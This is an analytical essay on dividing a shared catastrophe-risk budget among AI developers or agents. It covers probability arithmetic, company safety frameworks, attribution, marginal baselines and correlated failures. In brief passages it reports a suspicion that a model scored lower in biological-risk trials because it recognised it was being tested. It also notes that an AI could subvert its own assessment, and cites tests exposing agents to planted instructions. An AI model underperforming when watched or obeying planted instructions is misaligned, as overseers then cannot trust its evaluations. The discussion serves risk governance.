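# Dividing a shared risk budget among AI agents or developers

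## What a shared risk budget is and why someone might have to divide one

A shared risk budget is a limit on the total risk that several parties may create in a stated period. The parties might be companies that develop AI models, or AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) that one firm runs side by side. Whoever sets the limit, whether a regulator, a standards body or the operator of the agents, must then decide how much of the budget each party may use. As far as public documents show, nobody has done this for AI developers. The nearest precedent is in space exploration, where nations received shares of an agreed limit on the probability of contaminating Mars.

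*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) contrasts two international standards' definitions of risk. ISO 31000, a general standard for organisations, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which includes good effects as well as bad ones. ISO/IEC Guide 51, a safety standard, defines it as the combination of the probability and severity of harm to people. The paper gives priority to the safety standard for the most capable AI systems. A risk budget also needs the safety definition, because its ceiling has to be a number. The simplest budget covers a single kind of event, such as a catastrophe of a given size, so the risk is just the probability of that event.

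A party is whoever receives a share of the budget, and its share is the amount of risk it may create. If risks simply added up, a budget of 0.3% a year for three companies could be divided into three shares of 0.1%, or one of 0.2% and two of 0.05%. Risks often do not add up this way, which causes much of the difficulty of dividing a budget.

### Why a limit on each company does not limit the total

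In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes forecasts and policy proposals about AI, described four ways the US government could slow development of the most capable models in *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). The first is a temporary pause. The second requires companies to use minimum fractions of their computing power for serving outside customers and for openly published safety work. The third caps the capability of the models that companies may use to automate AI research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues call these three imperfect proxies for the real aim of lowering risk. Their fourth option limits risk directly. Outside assessors would estimate the risk that companies create, and the government would enforce a maximum. Their example of such a rule is "companies must incur less than 1% existential risk per month", where existential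 risk means the chance of human extinction or an equally final disaster.

The wording doesn't make clear whether the 1% is for each company or for all of them together. The first reading seems more natural, since Lifland and colleagues also expect the rule to make companies agree on safer algorithms because this would lower each company's risk level.

On that reading the total is large. A company that uses its full allowance has a 99% chance of getting through a month without a catastrophe. Its chance of getting through twelve months is 0.99 multiplied by itself twelve times, about 89%, so the risk for the year is about 11%. With five such companies, and with risks that are independent of one another (a catastrophe at one is neither more nor less likely because of what happens at another), there are sixty company-months to get through:

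1 − 0.99⁶⁰ ≈ 0.45

Even though every company has obeyed the rule, the chance of at least one catastrophe in the year is about 45%. With twelve companies it would be about 76%. These figures are upper limits, since a company might stay well below its allowance, and they assume that the companies' risks are independent. If the five companies ran such similar models that a single hidden flaw would cause disaster at all of them or at none, the chance could be as low as 11%. If one company's product made another's more dangerous, the chance could be higher than 45%.

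A regulator could respond by tightening the rule to about 0.2% a month for each of the five companies, which would hold their combined risk to 1%. But to arrive at 0.2%, the regulator has to choose a total and divide it by the number of companies, which means dividing a risk budget equally. If a sixth company enters at 0.2%, the total exceeds the ceiling again until someone reduces the other shares.

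Operators of AI agents face the same arithmetic with more parties. Suppose an agent has one chance in 100,000 of doing something seriously destructive on a given day, which may look acceptable for a single agent. A firm that runs a thousand of them, again with independent risks, faces about a 1% chance every day and about a 97% chance over a year. The firm can divide the risk budget however it likes because it owns all the agents, but rival developers have no common owner who could impose a division on them.

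### What developers have committed to

So far, each developer has set its own limits. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen AI companies agreed to publish protocols for evaluating and reducing severe risks from their models, and four more joined later. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models. A protocol typically names capability thresholds, such as the ability to help people with basic training make a biological weapon, and describes the safeguards the company will apply when one of its own models reaches a threshold.

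The thresholds are hard to compare. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) examines those for cyberattacks, among other dangers. In the versions it covers, Google's threshold was based on the additional harm expected from a model, OpenAI's was based on what the model could do, and Anthropic had dropped its cyber category. The paper proposes a common minimum threshold with a shared procedure for measuring it. This would help an auditor tell whether two companies were keeping the same promise, but it would not cap the total risk, because each additional company that met the minimum would still add some.

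The three companies all acknowledge, in different ways, that they do not control the outcome alone. Anthropic says so most plainly in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective July 8, 2026. It writes that the overall level of catastrophic risk "depends on the actions of multiple AI developers, not just one", and that "what matters is the risk to the ecosystem as a whole". Anthropic gives this as its reason for changing the policy. It had originally promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, a research institute for AI governance. Anthropic now fears that if one developer paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, though it adds that this situation has not yet arisen. It therefore keeps one list of measures it plans to take whatever others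 do and another of more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following unilaterally. Some of its other commitments apply only where it can be confident that its competitors are doing the same.

In its *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026), Google makes a narrower point about safeguards. It calls the safety of the most capable models a global public good and writes that its own safeguards would be effective for society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". But Google decides whether a risk is acceptable one model at a time, and only for its own models.

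OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) treats other developers as a possible source of background danger. OpenAI could adjust its own safeguards, subject to conditions, if a rival were to release a highly capable system without comparable safeguards and "significantly increase the baseline risk of severe harm". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the framework was being revised. OpenAI was still using the existing thresholds on September 1, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra was the first to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity.

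Anterola and colleagues take the three statements as evidence of a coordination problem, which seems right, but the statements fall far short of a risk budget. A company can accept that total risk matters and still measure only its own contribution, particularly when nobody has specified a total or has the authority to divide one.

Calls for shared limits have grown since then. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that industry executives and researchers increasingly doubt they could safely slow down alone. In September 2026 OpenAI wrote that technical work inside individual laboratories "will not be enough" and asked for shared standards, including on when development should slow or stop. On November 30 its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how capable AI may become relative to people in OpenAI's *People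 must remain in control of the future*. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) points out that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the limit. Even with those details settled, the proposal would set the same capability ceiling for every laboratory. Ten laboratories just below that ceiling would all comply, but they would probably create more risk than one.

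Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has made a comparison that is closer to a divided budget. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes an essay in which he argued for a "speed limit" on AI that develops improved versions of itself, and likened it to the Cold War treaties that capped numbers of missiles. A treaty that caps each side's missiles also caps the total. However, risk is harder to count than missiles, and the risk from one developer's AI can grow because of what another developer builds, which is not true of a country's missile count.

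### An example with three developers

Risk can behave in exactly that way, and a small example shows how. The figures in it are fictitious and describe no real company.

In an example with three developers, A, B and C, one point of risk is a 0.01% chance of a catastrophe per year, so ten points are a 0.1% chance, or one in a thousand. The joint risk function, c(S), gives the risk when only the developers in group S operate. For example, c(A) is the risk when only A operates, and c(AB) is the risk when A and B operate but C does not. If nobody operates, the risk from these developers is zero. Three developers can form seven groups of one or more, so defining the function requires seven numbers.

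| Who operates | Joint risk (points) | Chance per year | Sum of the separate risks | Extra risk from interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.10% | 10 | 0 |
| B | 20 | 0.20% | 20 | 0 |
| C | 30 | 0.30% | 30 | 0 |
| A and B | 42 | 0.42% | 30 | 12 |
| A and C | 40 | 0.40% | 40 | 0 |
| B and C | 62 | 0.62% | 50 | 12 |
| A, B and C | 90 | 0.90% | 60 | 30 |

In an imaginary example, A sells a tool that finds weaknesses in software, which alone creates 10 points of risk. B runs agents that act online with little supervision, for 20 points, and C has the most capable general model, for 30. An attacker who can give A's findings to B's agents is more dangerous than one who has only A's tool or only B's agents, so there are 12 extra points of risk when A and B both operate. There are also 12 extra points when B and C both operate, because B's agents become more capable when C's model directs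 them. A's tool and C's model do not work together, so their risks add up to 40.

When all three operate, the total risk is 90 points. Their separate risks account for 60 and the two interactions add 24. The other 6 exist only when all three are present, for example because some attack needs the tool, the agents and the model at once.

(Strictly speaking, independent probabilities do not add exactly, which is why five companies at 11% came to 45% and not to 57%. At probabilities as small as these the error is about a tenth of a point, and it is safe to ignore.)

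Suppose a regulator sets a budget of 30 points. A rule that no developer may create more than 30 points on its own would change nothing, because all three already comply. Their joint risk is still three times the budget. Allowing only A and B to operate would also exceed the budget, since their separate risks add up to exactly 30 but together they create 42. No two of the developers fit within the budget as they currently operate, so either two of them have to stop, or those that continue have to make their operations safer or smaller.

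### Attribution and rationing

The regulator in the example has to work out how much of the existing 90 points is due to each developer (attribution) and decide how much of the permitted 30 points each may use (rationing).

Interactions between the developers make the risk hard to attribute. One method assigns each developer the risk it would create alone, which is 10 points for A, 20 for B and 30 for C. This accounts for only 60 of the 90 points. Another method assigns each developer the amount by which the risk would fall if that developer left. Without A, the risk would fall from 90 points to 62, so A would be assigned 28 points. B would be assigned 50 and C 48. These shares add up to 126 points, which is 36 too many, because the method counts the interaction between A and B twice, does the same for B and C, and counts the last 6 points three times. Both methods use correct figures, so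 A has grounds for saying that it causes 10 points and its critics have grounds for saying 28. More accurate measurement would not settle their disagreement. They need a rule for dividing risk that developers cause jointly.

Rationing would be hard even if everyone accepted the attribution. The budget allows only 30 of the 90 points of risk, so someone has to give something up. The regulator might cut every developer's risk by the same proportion, give each developer an equal share of the budget, auction the shares, or favour the developer whose products do the most good. If B's agents speed up medical research, for example, the regulator might reasonably give B the largest share even if attribution shows that B is responsible for more of the risk than anyone else.

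The questions can also come up separately. A court or an insurer may need to know who caused a risk without having any ceiling to enforce. A regulator can hand out equal shares without knowing how the present risk arose, but it will need an attribution rule to check whether developers have kept within them. Suppose each of the three developers receives 10 points, and B makes its agents safer until they create exactly 10 points on their own. If B's agents and A's tool still create another 5 points in combination, whether B has kept within its share depends on how many of those 5 points are attributed to B.

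## Setting the total and the unit it is counted in

Before dividing a budget, a regulator has to decide which harms to count, how severe they must be, over what period to count them and in what unit. It also has to choose the total, and there is no accepted way to do that. METR (2025) found no consensus on what counts as an "acceptable level" of risk from AI. Some of these seemingly technical choices determine which party receives the larger share.

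### Which harms count

The thresholds in existing definitions of a catastrophe differ by more than a factor of ten, and a budget has to cover more events if the threshold is lower. California's law on the most capable models, SB 53, covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), xAI's definition starts at more than a hundred deaths or $1 billion of damage from certain kinds of attack, and OpenAI's at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A terrorist cyberattack on a power grid that killed 500 people would count under SB 53 and xAI's definition but not under OpenAI's.

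*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) describes harm that builds up through many uses and decisions rather than from a single event. For example, an institution may keep relying on similar AI recommendations and so reinforce the same bias across many cases. A budget for the probability of a catastrophe does not cover such harm, so the regulator would need a separate rule for it.

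### Probability or expected harm

A risk budget can limit either the probability of a defined event or the expected harm, which is the sum, over all possible events, of each event's probability multiplied by the harm it would do. *CENTRY* (2026), a method for monitoring AI systems, uses expected harm and sets a risk budget for each component of a system.

The choice of unit can reverse two parties' shares of the total risk. Suppose a catastrophe is any event that kills at least 1,000 people. Developer X has a 0.2% chance per year of causing one that kills 1,000, and developer Y has a 0.05% chance of causing one that kills 16,000. X accounts for 80% of their combined risk if the unit is the probability of a catastrophe, but only 20% if the unit is expected deaths, because X's expected toll is 2 deaths per year and Y's is 8.

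| Developer | Chance per year | Deaths if it happens | Share of total probability | Expected deaths per year | Share of expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 20 points | 1,000 | 80% | 2 | 20% |
| Y | 5 points | 16,000 | 20% | 8 | 80% |

A regulator that counts probability will put pressure on X first. Closing X would remove 80% of the measured risk but only 20% of the expected deaths. If the regulator defined a catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5,000 people, X would not appear in a probability budget.

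Probability does not reflect how far an event goes beyond the threshold. Expected harm does, but it treats ten thousand accidents with one death each as equal to one accident with ten thousand deaths. It also requires putting a number on the harm, which is hard to do for human extinction.

### Putting numbers on the harm

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), written when most company frameworks were new or still unwritten, recommended that companies use risk limits indirectly. Companies would state how much risk they accept, specifying the type of risk, the period and the territory, and use that limit to help set capability thresholds. They would then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions, because risk estimates were too unreliable to use directly. Koessler and colleagues thought regulators should ultimately set the risk limits,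 and that the limits could be used more directly as estimates improved.

Anterola and colleagues tried to produce such estimates in July 2026. For each way in which an attacker might use AI, they multiply three numbers:

expected harm = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

They do this once with AI and once without, then add up the differences. A final multiplier reflects who can use the model. It is 1 for public access through a developer's servers, lower when only vetted users have access, and possibly higher for open weights, which anyone can download and modify.

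Their cyber example starts from about $500 billion of cybercrime damage a year without AI, with a plausible range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Public access to a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, released to selected organisations in April 2026, would add about $68 billion. To limit the increase to $1 billion, safeguards would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access.

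These figures illustrate the method and are a poor guide to the actual harm. Anterola and colleagues chose most of the inputs themselves and assumed that AI does not help defenders. About 73% of the added harm comes from phishing and other common crimes, so a budget in expected dollars would mostly limit those crimes, which is probably not what a regulator worried about catastrophe intends. The $1 billion benchmark is also a poor comparison, because SB 53 applies it to a single incident, while the $68 billion is a yearly total for many incidents, most of them small.

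The same method produced no number for biological weapons. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare in modern times that the number of attempts per year is effectively zero. Nobody has observed how often a complete attack succeeds, and the death toll of one is hypothetical. Experts can estimate all three quantities, but there is no record to check their estimates against. Trials of how much a model helps people plan such an attack don't provide that record. In Anthropic's trials, participants' scores rose by a factor of 1.82 with one model and 1.97 with its successor, while Anthropic judged the model after that slightly less helpful. The samples were small and the results came without confidence intervals, so the pattern may be noise.

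For a third danger, AI that speeds up AI research, Anterola and colleagues proposed a threshold based on pace instead of estimating harm. A model crosses it if it causes AI to progress at least five times faster than the trend for at least three months.

### One budget or one for each type of risk

Cybercrime losses in dollars, the pace of research and an unknown amount of biological risk cannot be added together. A single budget would need a common unit, such as the chance of an event that kills more than a given number of people, and someone would have to convert each type of risk into that unit. Ziosi and colleagues describe methods from other fields, including weighted sums, but report little research on whether they work for advanced AI.

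The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies that sign it to set a measurable threshold for each systemic risk they identify, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025). Separate limits stop a developer from using its whole allowance on the most frightening danger, but they leave the overall total unstated. For example, a regulator that allows 10 points each for cyber, biological and loss-of-control risk has allowed about 30 points in total.

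Separate budgets for different types of risk look more workable for now, because a single budget requires trustworthy comparisons between them. A single budget would be more flexible, though. Some risk standards accept a higher risk in one place if an equal or greater reduction is made elsewhere, which lets a developer reduce risk where doing so is cheapest.

### The period

If the parties use all of a 0.3% yearly budget every year, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a century is about 26%. A regulator concerned with irreversible harm therefore needs a long-run total as well as a yearly one. With only a long-run total, such as 3% over ten years, the parties could take all the risk in the first year, before anyone had learned much.

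*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) gives a theoretical argument for short periods. In its model, a firm can scale up a technology but never scale it back, and both the firm and the regulator learn about the technology's dangers from its use and from waiting. The firm may know more than the regulator, and it cares less about harm to others. The regulator gets the best worst-case guarantee by capping how far the firm may scale up in each period and revising the cap as evidence arrives. It sets the cap at the level it would choose if it controlled the technology itself. If the firm goes slower, perhaps because of something only it knows, the outcome is at least as good for the regulator.

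This model caps the scale of a technology rather than its risk, and it includes only one firm. Still, the result supports a yearly budget that the regulator can revise, rather than a fixed allowance for a decade.

### How aviation and nuclear regulators set limits per unit

Aviation regulators have divided a total risk equally among possible failures. In the United States, the probability of a failure that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour, a 1988 Federal Aviation Administration figure that Ziosi and colleagues cite. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency explains the number's origin in its guidance on aircraft systems, AMC 25.1309. Historically there was about one serious accident per million flight-hours, and system failures caused about a tenth of these. Regulators therefore set a total of one in ten million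 per flight-hour for all system failures. Engineers could tell whether a design met that total only after analysing every system together, so the regulators assumed, arbitrarily by their own account, that an aircraft has about a hundred possible catastrophic failures. Dividing the total equally among them gives one in a billion each.

Air traffic planners use a similar figure, called a target level of safety. Where aircraft fly with reduced vertical separation, the International Civil Aviation Organization's target is five fatal accidents per billion flight-hours from loss of that separation. Half of this is for technical errors in holding height, leaving the other half for mistakes by pilots and controllers.

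Both limits depend on an assumption about quantity. An aircraft with two hundred possible catastrophic failures could meet the limit on each one and still have twice the intended total risk. Because the unit is a flight-hour, twice as much flying means twice as many expected accidents. A limit on risk per task for AI agents would likewise control the average risk but let the total grow with use.

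Nuclear regulators face this problem at sites with several reactors. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's benchmark for severe damage to a reactor core is one in 10,000 per reactor per year, so a site with four reactors that just meet it has roughly four times the risk of a site with one. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation sets targets for accidents at each facility and also limits the risk from the whole site. For a person living outside the site, it treats a yearly risk of death from accidents anywhere on the site as unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million. An additional reactor has to fit within the same limit.

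### How much to hold back

If the regulator hands out the whole budget, it has nothing left for risks that come from outside the group sharing it. Suppose the regulator sets a total ceiling of 40 points, holds back 10, and divides the other 30 among the three developers from the earlier example. It might keep 4 points for developers abroad whom it cannot control, 3 for companies that do not exist yet, and 3 for causes that nobody has identified.

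The 3 points reserved for newcomers are an allowance that the regulator can grant later, under whatever rule it has for their claims, while the 4 points reserved for outsiders are only a forecast. If a foreign developer creates 14 points, the regulator must either cut the three developers' budget from 30 to 20 or admit that the ceiling no longer holds. If outsiders create more than 40 points by themselves, the regulator cannot meet the ceiling, however tightly it restricts its own developers.

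The reserve for unknown causes must also cover errors in the estimates. The EU code requires a safety margin for these errors. According to Ziosi and colleagues, the margin should allow for models that improve after their assessment, tests that miss some of what a model can do, and safeguards that users get around. They add that companies often leave the margin out. No formula gives its proper size, but it should clearly be larger for biological risk than for cyber risk, because at least some of the inputs for cyber risk come from real incidents.

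### Absolute and marginal limits

All of the limits so far are absolute: they cap the total risk. A marginal limit caps how much a model adds to the risk that would exist without it. Many AI developers prefer marginal limits, which are easier to measure and often make sense. Cybercrime existed before AI, so *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates the risk without language models and then adds their effect. Koessler and colleagues also thought marginal limits were usually better for dangers that AI makes worse, as long as companies state the increase in absolute terms. They noted that 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more from shark attacks.

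Marginal risk depends on the baseline it is measured against. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a world without modern AI, such as one with only the technology of 2023, with a world that already includes the most dangerous models available. Under the second baseline, every release raises the level of risk against which the next one is measured.

Suppose the rule allows any release that adds no more than 5% to the risk already present, and the present risk is 90 points. Ten releases that each add the full 5% would comply with the rule but raise the risk to 90 × 1.05¹⁰, or about 147 points, a 63% increase. If the regulator had fixed the baseline at 90 points, the first release would have used up the allowance. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns for this reason that using existing models as the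 baseline could make total risk grow exponentially.

Under a principle used in European transport regulation, a new system must be at least as safe as the best existing ones, so the baseline cannot get worse. By contrast, clauses in some AI companies' frameworks allow a company to lower its standard when a competitor does. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of thirteen published frameworks referred in some way to risk relative to competitors' models. (Anthropic, one of the six, has since rewritten its policy.) OpenAI's clause has the most conditions. Before relaxing its safeguards in response to a rival's release, the company must confirm the facts, judge that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, announce it, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

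There is a reasonable case for these clauses. If an attacker can already get the same help from another model, extra safeguards cost money and may protect nobody. A careful developer that pays for them may also lose customers to a careless one. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) applies the same reasoning to open-weight models, which add little risk if they only reproduce abilities that are already cheap and easy to obtain.

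But as Williams and colleagues point out, this reasoning holds only if attackers know about the weaker model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using both. These conditions often fail. Accidents are different because the number of people a model might harm grows with its number of users, whatever rivals do.

Even when the conditions hold, marginal limits can leave no one responsible for a risk. Suppose two developers sell equivalent models, and an attacker needs only one of them to create a 10-point risk. Each developer can truthfully say that it adds nothing, since the risk would still be 10 points if it withdrew. Williams and colleagues compare this to the case of a worker who gets a fatal cancer after working in five asbestos mines, when exposure in any two would have been enough. Each mine's operator could argue that its own precautions would have made no difference, yet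 some courts would hold all of them liable.

When risks are high, the risk a developer adds to the total can be far smaller than the risk it poses alone. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Marginal risk is BS* imagines three developers, each with an independent 80% chance of causing a disaster. The chance of disaster is 96% with two of them and 99.2% with all three, so the third adds only 3.2 percentage points, although anyone would consider its 80% risk intolerable.

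Marginal estimates are still useful for deciding which safeguards are worth paying for. To control the total risk, a regulator also needs a ceiling that does not rise with each release.

### Whether to set a number at all

One moral objection to a risk budget is that a limit of 0.3% a year can look like permission to gamble with other people's lives up to that amount. It also gives a developer below its share no reason to become safer. British nuclear practice partly answers this objection by requiring operators whose risk is between the unacceptable level and the broadly acceptable one to reduce it as far as is reasonably practicable. Someone who thinks no chance of extinction is tolerable can also argue for a budget of zero, which would bar everyone from operating a system with any such risk.

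A second objection is that the number would make guesses look precise. The biological evidence supports this, and MIRI's *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* gives a further reason to doubt methods borrowed from older industries. MIRI, a research institute concerned with extinction risk from AI, points out that the worst accident in those industries falls far short of extinction, and that the systems assessed there cannot actively subvert the assessment, whereas an AI model might. Anterola and colleagues suspect that one model may have scored lower in the biological trials because it recognised that it was being tested.

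Koessler and colleagues give the usual reply, that companies already decide how much risk to accept every time they release a model but leave the amount unstated. Stelling and colleagues reach the same conclusion after reviewing twelve company frameworks. None of the frameworks expressed risk tolerance as a combination of probability and severity, so each company set its tolerance implicitly through its choice of safeguards. Outsiders cannot easily challenge an implicit tolerance or notice when it becomes less strict.

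This reply is a convincing argument for stating a total, but it doesn't improve the estimates. A regulator can account for the uncertainty by comparing the upper end of each estimate with the ceiling, so that a developer with poor evidence has less room to operate. For biological risk, even the upper end would rest on judgments about attacks that have never happened, so the capability thresholds that Koessler and colleagues recommended in 2024 still seem the better basis for day-to-day decisions there.

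## Estimating how the parties' risks combine

To compare the parties' total risk with the ceiling, a regulator has to estimate the joint risk function, c(S), for the group that is operating. To attribute the risk, it also has to estimate c(S) for smaller groups. There is no agreed method for making these estimates. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop of 22 experts, found no consensus on how to model AI risk even for a single system.

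### Listing the ways harm could happen

Engineers estimate the risk of a rare accident by breaking the accident into steps. The US Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees, two diagrams that are now standard. A fault tree starts from the accident, such as damage to a reactor core, and works back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. An event tree starts from one failure and works forward through what could happen next.

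*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* adapts this approach to AI. Analysts choose scenarios by combining a type of attacker, a target and a method of attack, then break each scenario into steps. Experts estimate ranges for the number of attempts, the chance that each step succeeds and the damage from a success. A computer then draws values from these ranges many times to produce a range for the total. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) uses a simpler version without numbers, a flowchart that connects the hazard, the event and the consequence.

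To build c(S), a regulator would do this for every group of developers, because some harm pathways exist only when particular developers operate together. In the three-developer example there are six pathways:

| Harm pathway | A and B | A and C | B and C | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's tool alone | 10 | 10 | – | 10 |
| B's agents alone | 20 | – | 20 | 20 |
| C's model alone | – | 30 | 30 | 30 |
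| B's agents using A's findings | 12 | – | – | 12 |
| B's agents directed by C's model | – | – | 12 | 12 |
| Tool, agents and model together | – | – | – | 6 |
| **Joint risk (points)** | **42** | **40** | **62** | **90** |

The columns can be added up only if no catastrophe appears in two rows. If one analyst lists "theft of a model" and another lists "attack on a power grid", an attack on the grid with a stolen model would count twice. The regulator can define the pathways so that each catastrophe belongs to exactly one of them. It can also simulate many years and count those with at least one catastrophe. Double counting is less of a problem for a budget measured in expected harm, because expected values add up even when the events are related, although the sum is too high if two attacks could kill the same people.

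A list of pathways will also be incomplete. Jackson and colleagues point out that the classical methods assume people can identify in advance most of the ways a system might fail. That assumption is reasonable for a reactor but poor for general-purpose AI, so the reserve for unknown causes has to cover the pathways the list leaves out.

### Independent risks and the simple sum

The method that gave 45% for sixty company-months in the first section also works for developers with different risks. If developer i has a probability pᵢ of causing a catastrophe in a year, and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 minus the chance that every developer gets through the year without one:

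c(S) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

For two developers, the combined risk is p₁ + p₂ − p₁p₂. The sum p₁ + p₂ counts twice the years in which both cause a catastrophe, and subtracting p₁p₂ corrects for this.

When independent risks are small, their sum is only slightly too high, by at most half of its own square. If the sum is 0.3%, the error is less than a thousandth of a percentage point. For the sixty company-months, the sum is 60% but the combined risk is 45%, so the approximation is useless there. Adding independent risks is accurate enough for any catastrophe budget that a regulator is likely to set.

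Even when events are not independent, the chance that at least one happens can't exceed the sum of their separate chances, because the sum counts every year with a catastrophe at least once. This limit is called the union bound. The chance also can't be lower than the largest of the separate chances. If three events have probabilities of 10, 20 and 30 points, the probability of at least one is therefore between 30 and 60 points, however the events are related.

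This rule applies to probabilities measured in the same circumstances. In the three-developer example, 10, 20 and 30 points are the risks when each developer operates alone, so their sum of 60 can be lower than the 90-point risk when all three operate. When all three operate, the chances of a catastrophe involving A, B and C are the 28, 50 and 48 points from the first section, which add up to 126, more than 90. A regulator that tests each developer in isolation and adds the results gets an upper limit only if operating together leaves each developer's risk unchanged.

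### When risks overlap

The total risk can be well below the sum of the parties' separate risks if a misuser needs only one of several models. Suppose three developers offer similar models, and the total risk is 20 points when any one operates, 30 when any two do, and 36 when all three do. Adding the three separate risks would give 60 points instead of 36.

Numbers like these arise when the same attackers could use more than one model. For example:

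- each developer has 6 points of risk from attackers who could use only its model (18 points in total)
- each pair of developers has 4 points from attackers who could use either of their models but not the third (12 points in total)
- the remaining 6 points come from attackers who could use any of the three

A developer operating alone contributes 20 points of risk, made up of 6 that are its own, 4 that it shares with each of the other two developers, and 6 that all three share. A second developer adds 10 points and a third adds only 6, because most of the attackers the third could help already have a model that works for them.

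If a regulator with a budget of 30 points added two developers' separate risks, it would get 40 points and allow only one to operate, even though their combined risk is exactly 30 points.

Overlap also occurs inside a single attack. Anterola and colleagues consider an intruder who can enter a network either by phishing or by exploiting a software flaw, and calculate the chance of getting in as 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q). This is again the formula for independent risks, but the probabilities of single steps are often large enough that the result is well below their sum. If each route works 30% of the time, the chance that at least one works is 51%, not 60%. If both routes fail against the same well-defended targets, the chance could be as low as 30%.

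### When risks compound

Anterola and colleagues multiply probabilities when an attack needs every one of several steps to succeed. This multiplication is one reason that two developers can create more risk together than the sum of their separate risks. Suppose an attack has two steps, each with a 10% chance of success, so that it works 1% of the time. A's tool raises the chance of the first step to 20%, and B's agents raise the chance of the second to 30%:

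| Who operates | First step | Second step | Attack succeeds | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10% | 10% | 1% | – |
| A | 20% | 10% | 2% | 1 percentage point |
| B | 10% | 30% | 3% | 2 percentage points |
| A and B | 20% | 30% | 6% | 5 percentage points |

The separate increases add up to 3 percentage points, but the combined increase is 5. The extra 2 points are an interaction, like the 12 points between A and B in the three-developer example.

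Risks can also compound without any technical connection between the systems. If B and C race each other to release products, each may spend less time on testing than it would as the only developer. Anterola and colleagues similarly expect a company that adopts a weak safety threshold to put pressure on the others to match it. This is plausible, but they do not measure the effect, so any number for it in c(BC) would be a judgment.

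Risks can both overlap and compound in the same system. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) exposed agents running on 16 models to hazards such as planted instructions and app faults, first one at a time and then in combination. Of the failures in the combined runs, 18.9% had not occurred with any of the hazards alone, and 21.1% had occurred with more than one of them individually. The experiment combined hazards, not developers, but it suggests that a regulator shouldn't assume all the interactions in c(S) have the same sign.

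### Common causes

Parties may also fail together because they share something, such as code, a cloud service or an underlying model. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) uses a method from reliability engineering that divides each agent's chance of failure into a part with a shared cause and an independent part.

The same division works for developers. Suppose three developers each have a risk of 20 points, and 10 of those come from a flaw in a software library that all three use. The flaw causes a disaster either at all three or at none, so its 10 points count only once. The total is 10 points for the flaw plus 10 for each developer's other risks, which makes 40 points instead of 60.

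If each party's own risk is held fixed, a common cause of failure lowers the chance of at least one catastrophe. But the catastrophe is likely to be larger, because three developers fail at once, and a budget that limits only the probability of catastrophe would not reflect this. A common cause also weakens any safeguard that depends on one system catching another's mistakes. If an agent fails on 1% of tasks and an independent monitor misses 1% of those failures, one task in 10,000 ends in an uncaught failure. If the monitor is a copy of the agent and misses half of the failures, the rate is one in 200, which is fifty times higher.

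*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) measured how often copies of a model fail together. In its main test of 18,000 tasks, one agent handed its work to another and a fixed program scored the results. When both agents ran on the same small model, both failed on 90% of the tasks on which either failed. Both failed on about 36% of all tasks, compared with about 15% if their failures had been independent. The paper's figures also imply that at least one agent failed on about 40% of tasks, compared with 62% under independence, so the common cause had both effects described above.

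Using a different model for one of the agents weakened the connection between their failures but left much of it in place. With models from two vendors, both agents still failed on 79% of the tasks where at least one failed. Some of this overlap probably comes from the handoff, since the second agent has to work with whatever the first passes on. Whether two different models came from the same vendor made no reliable difference.

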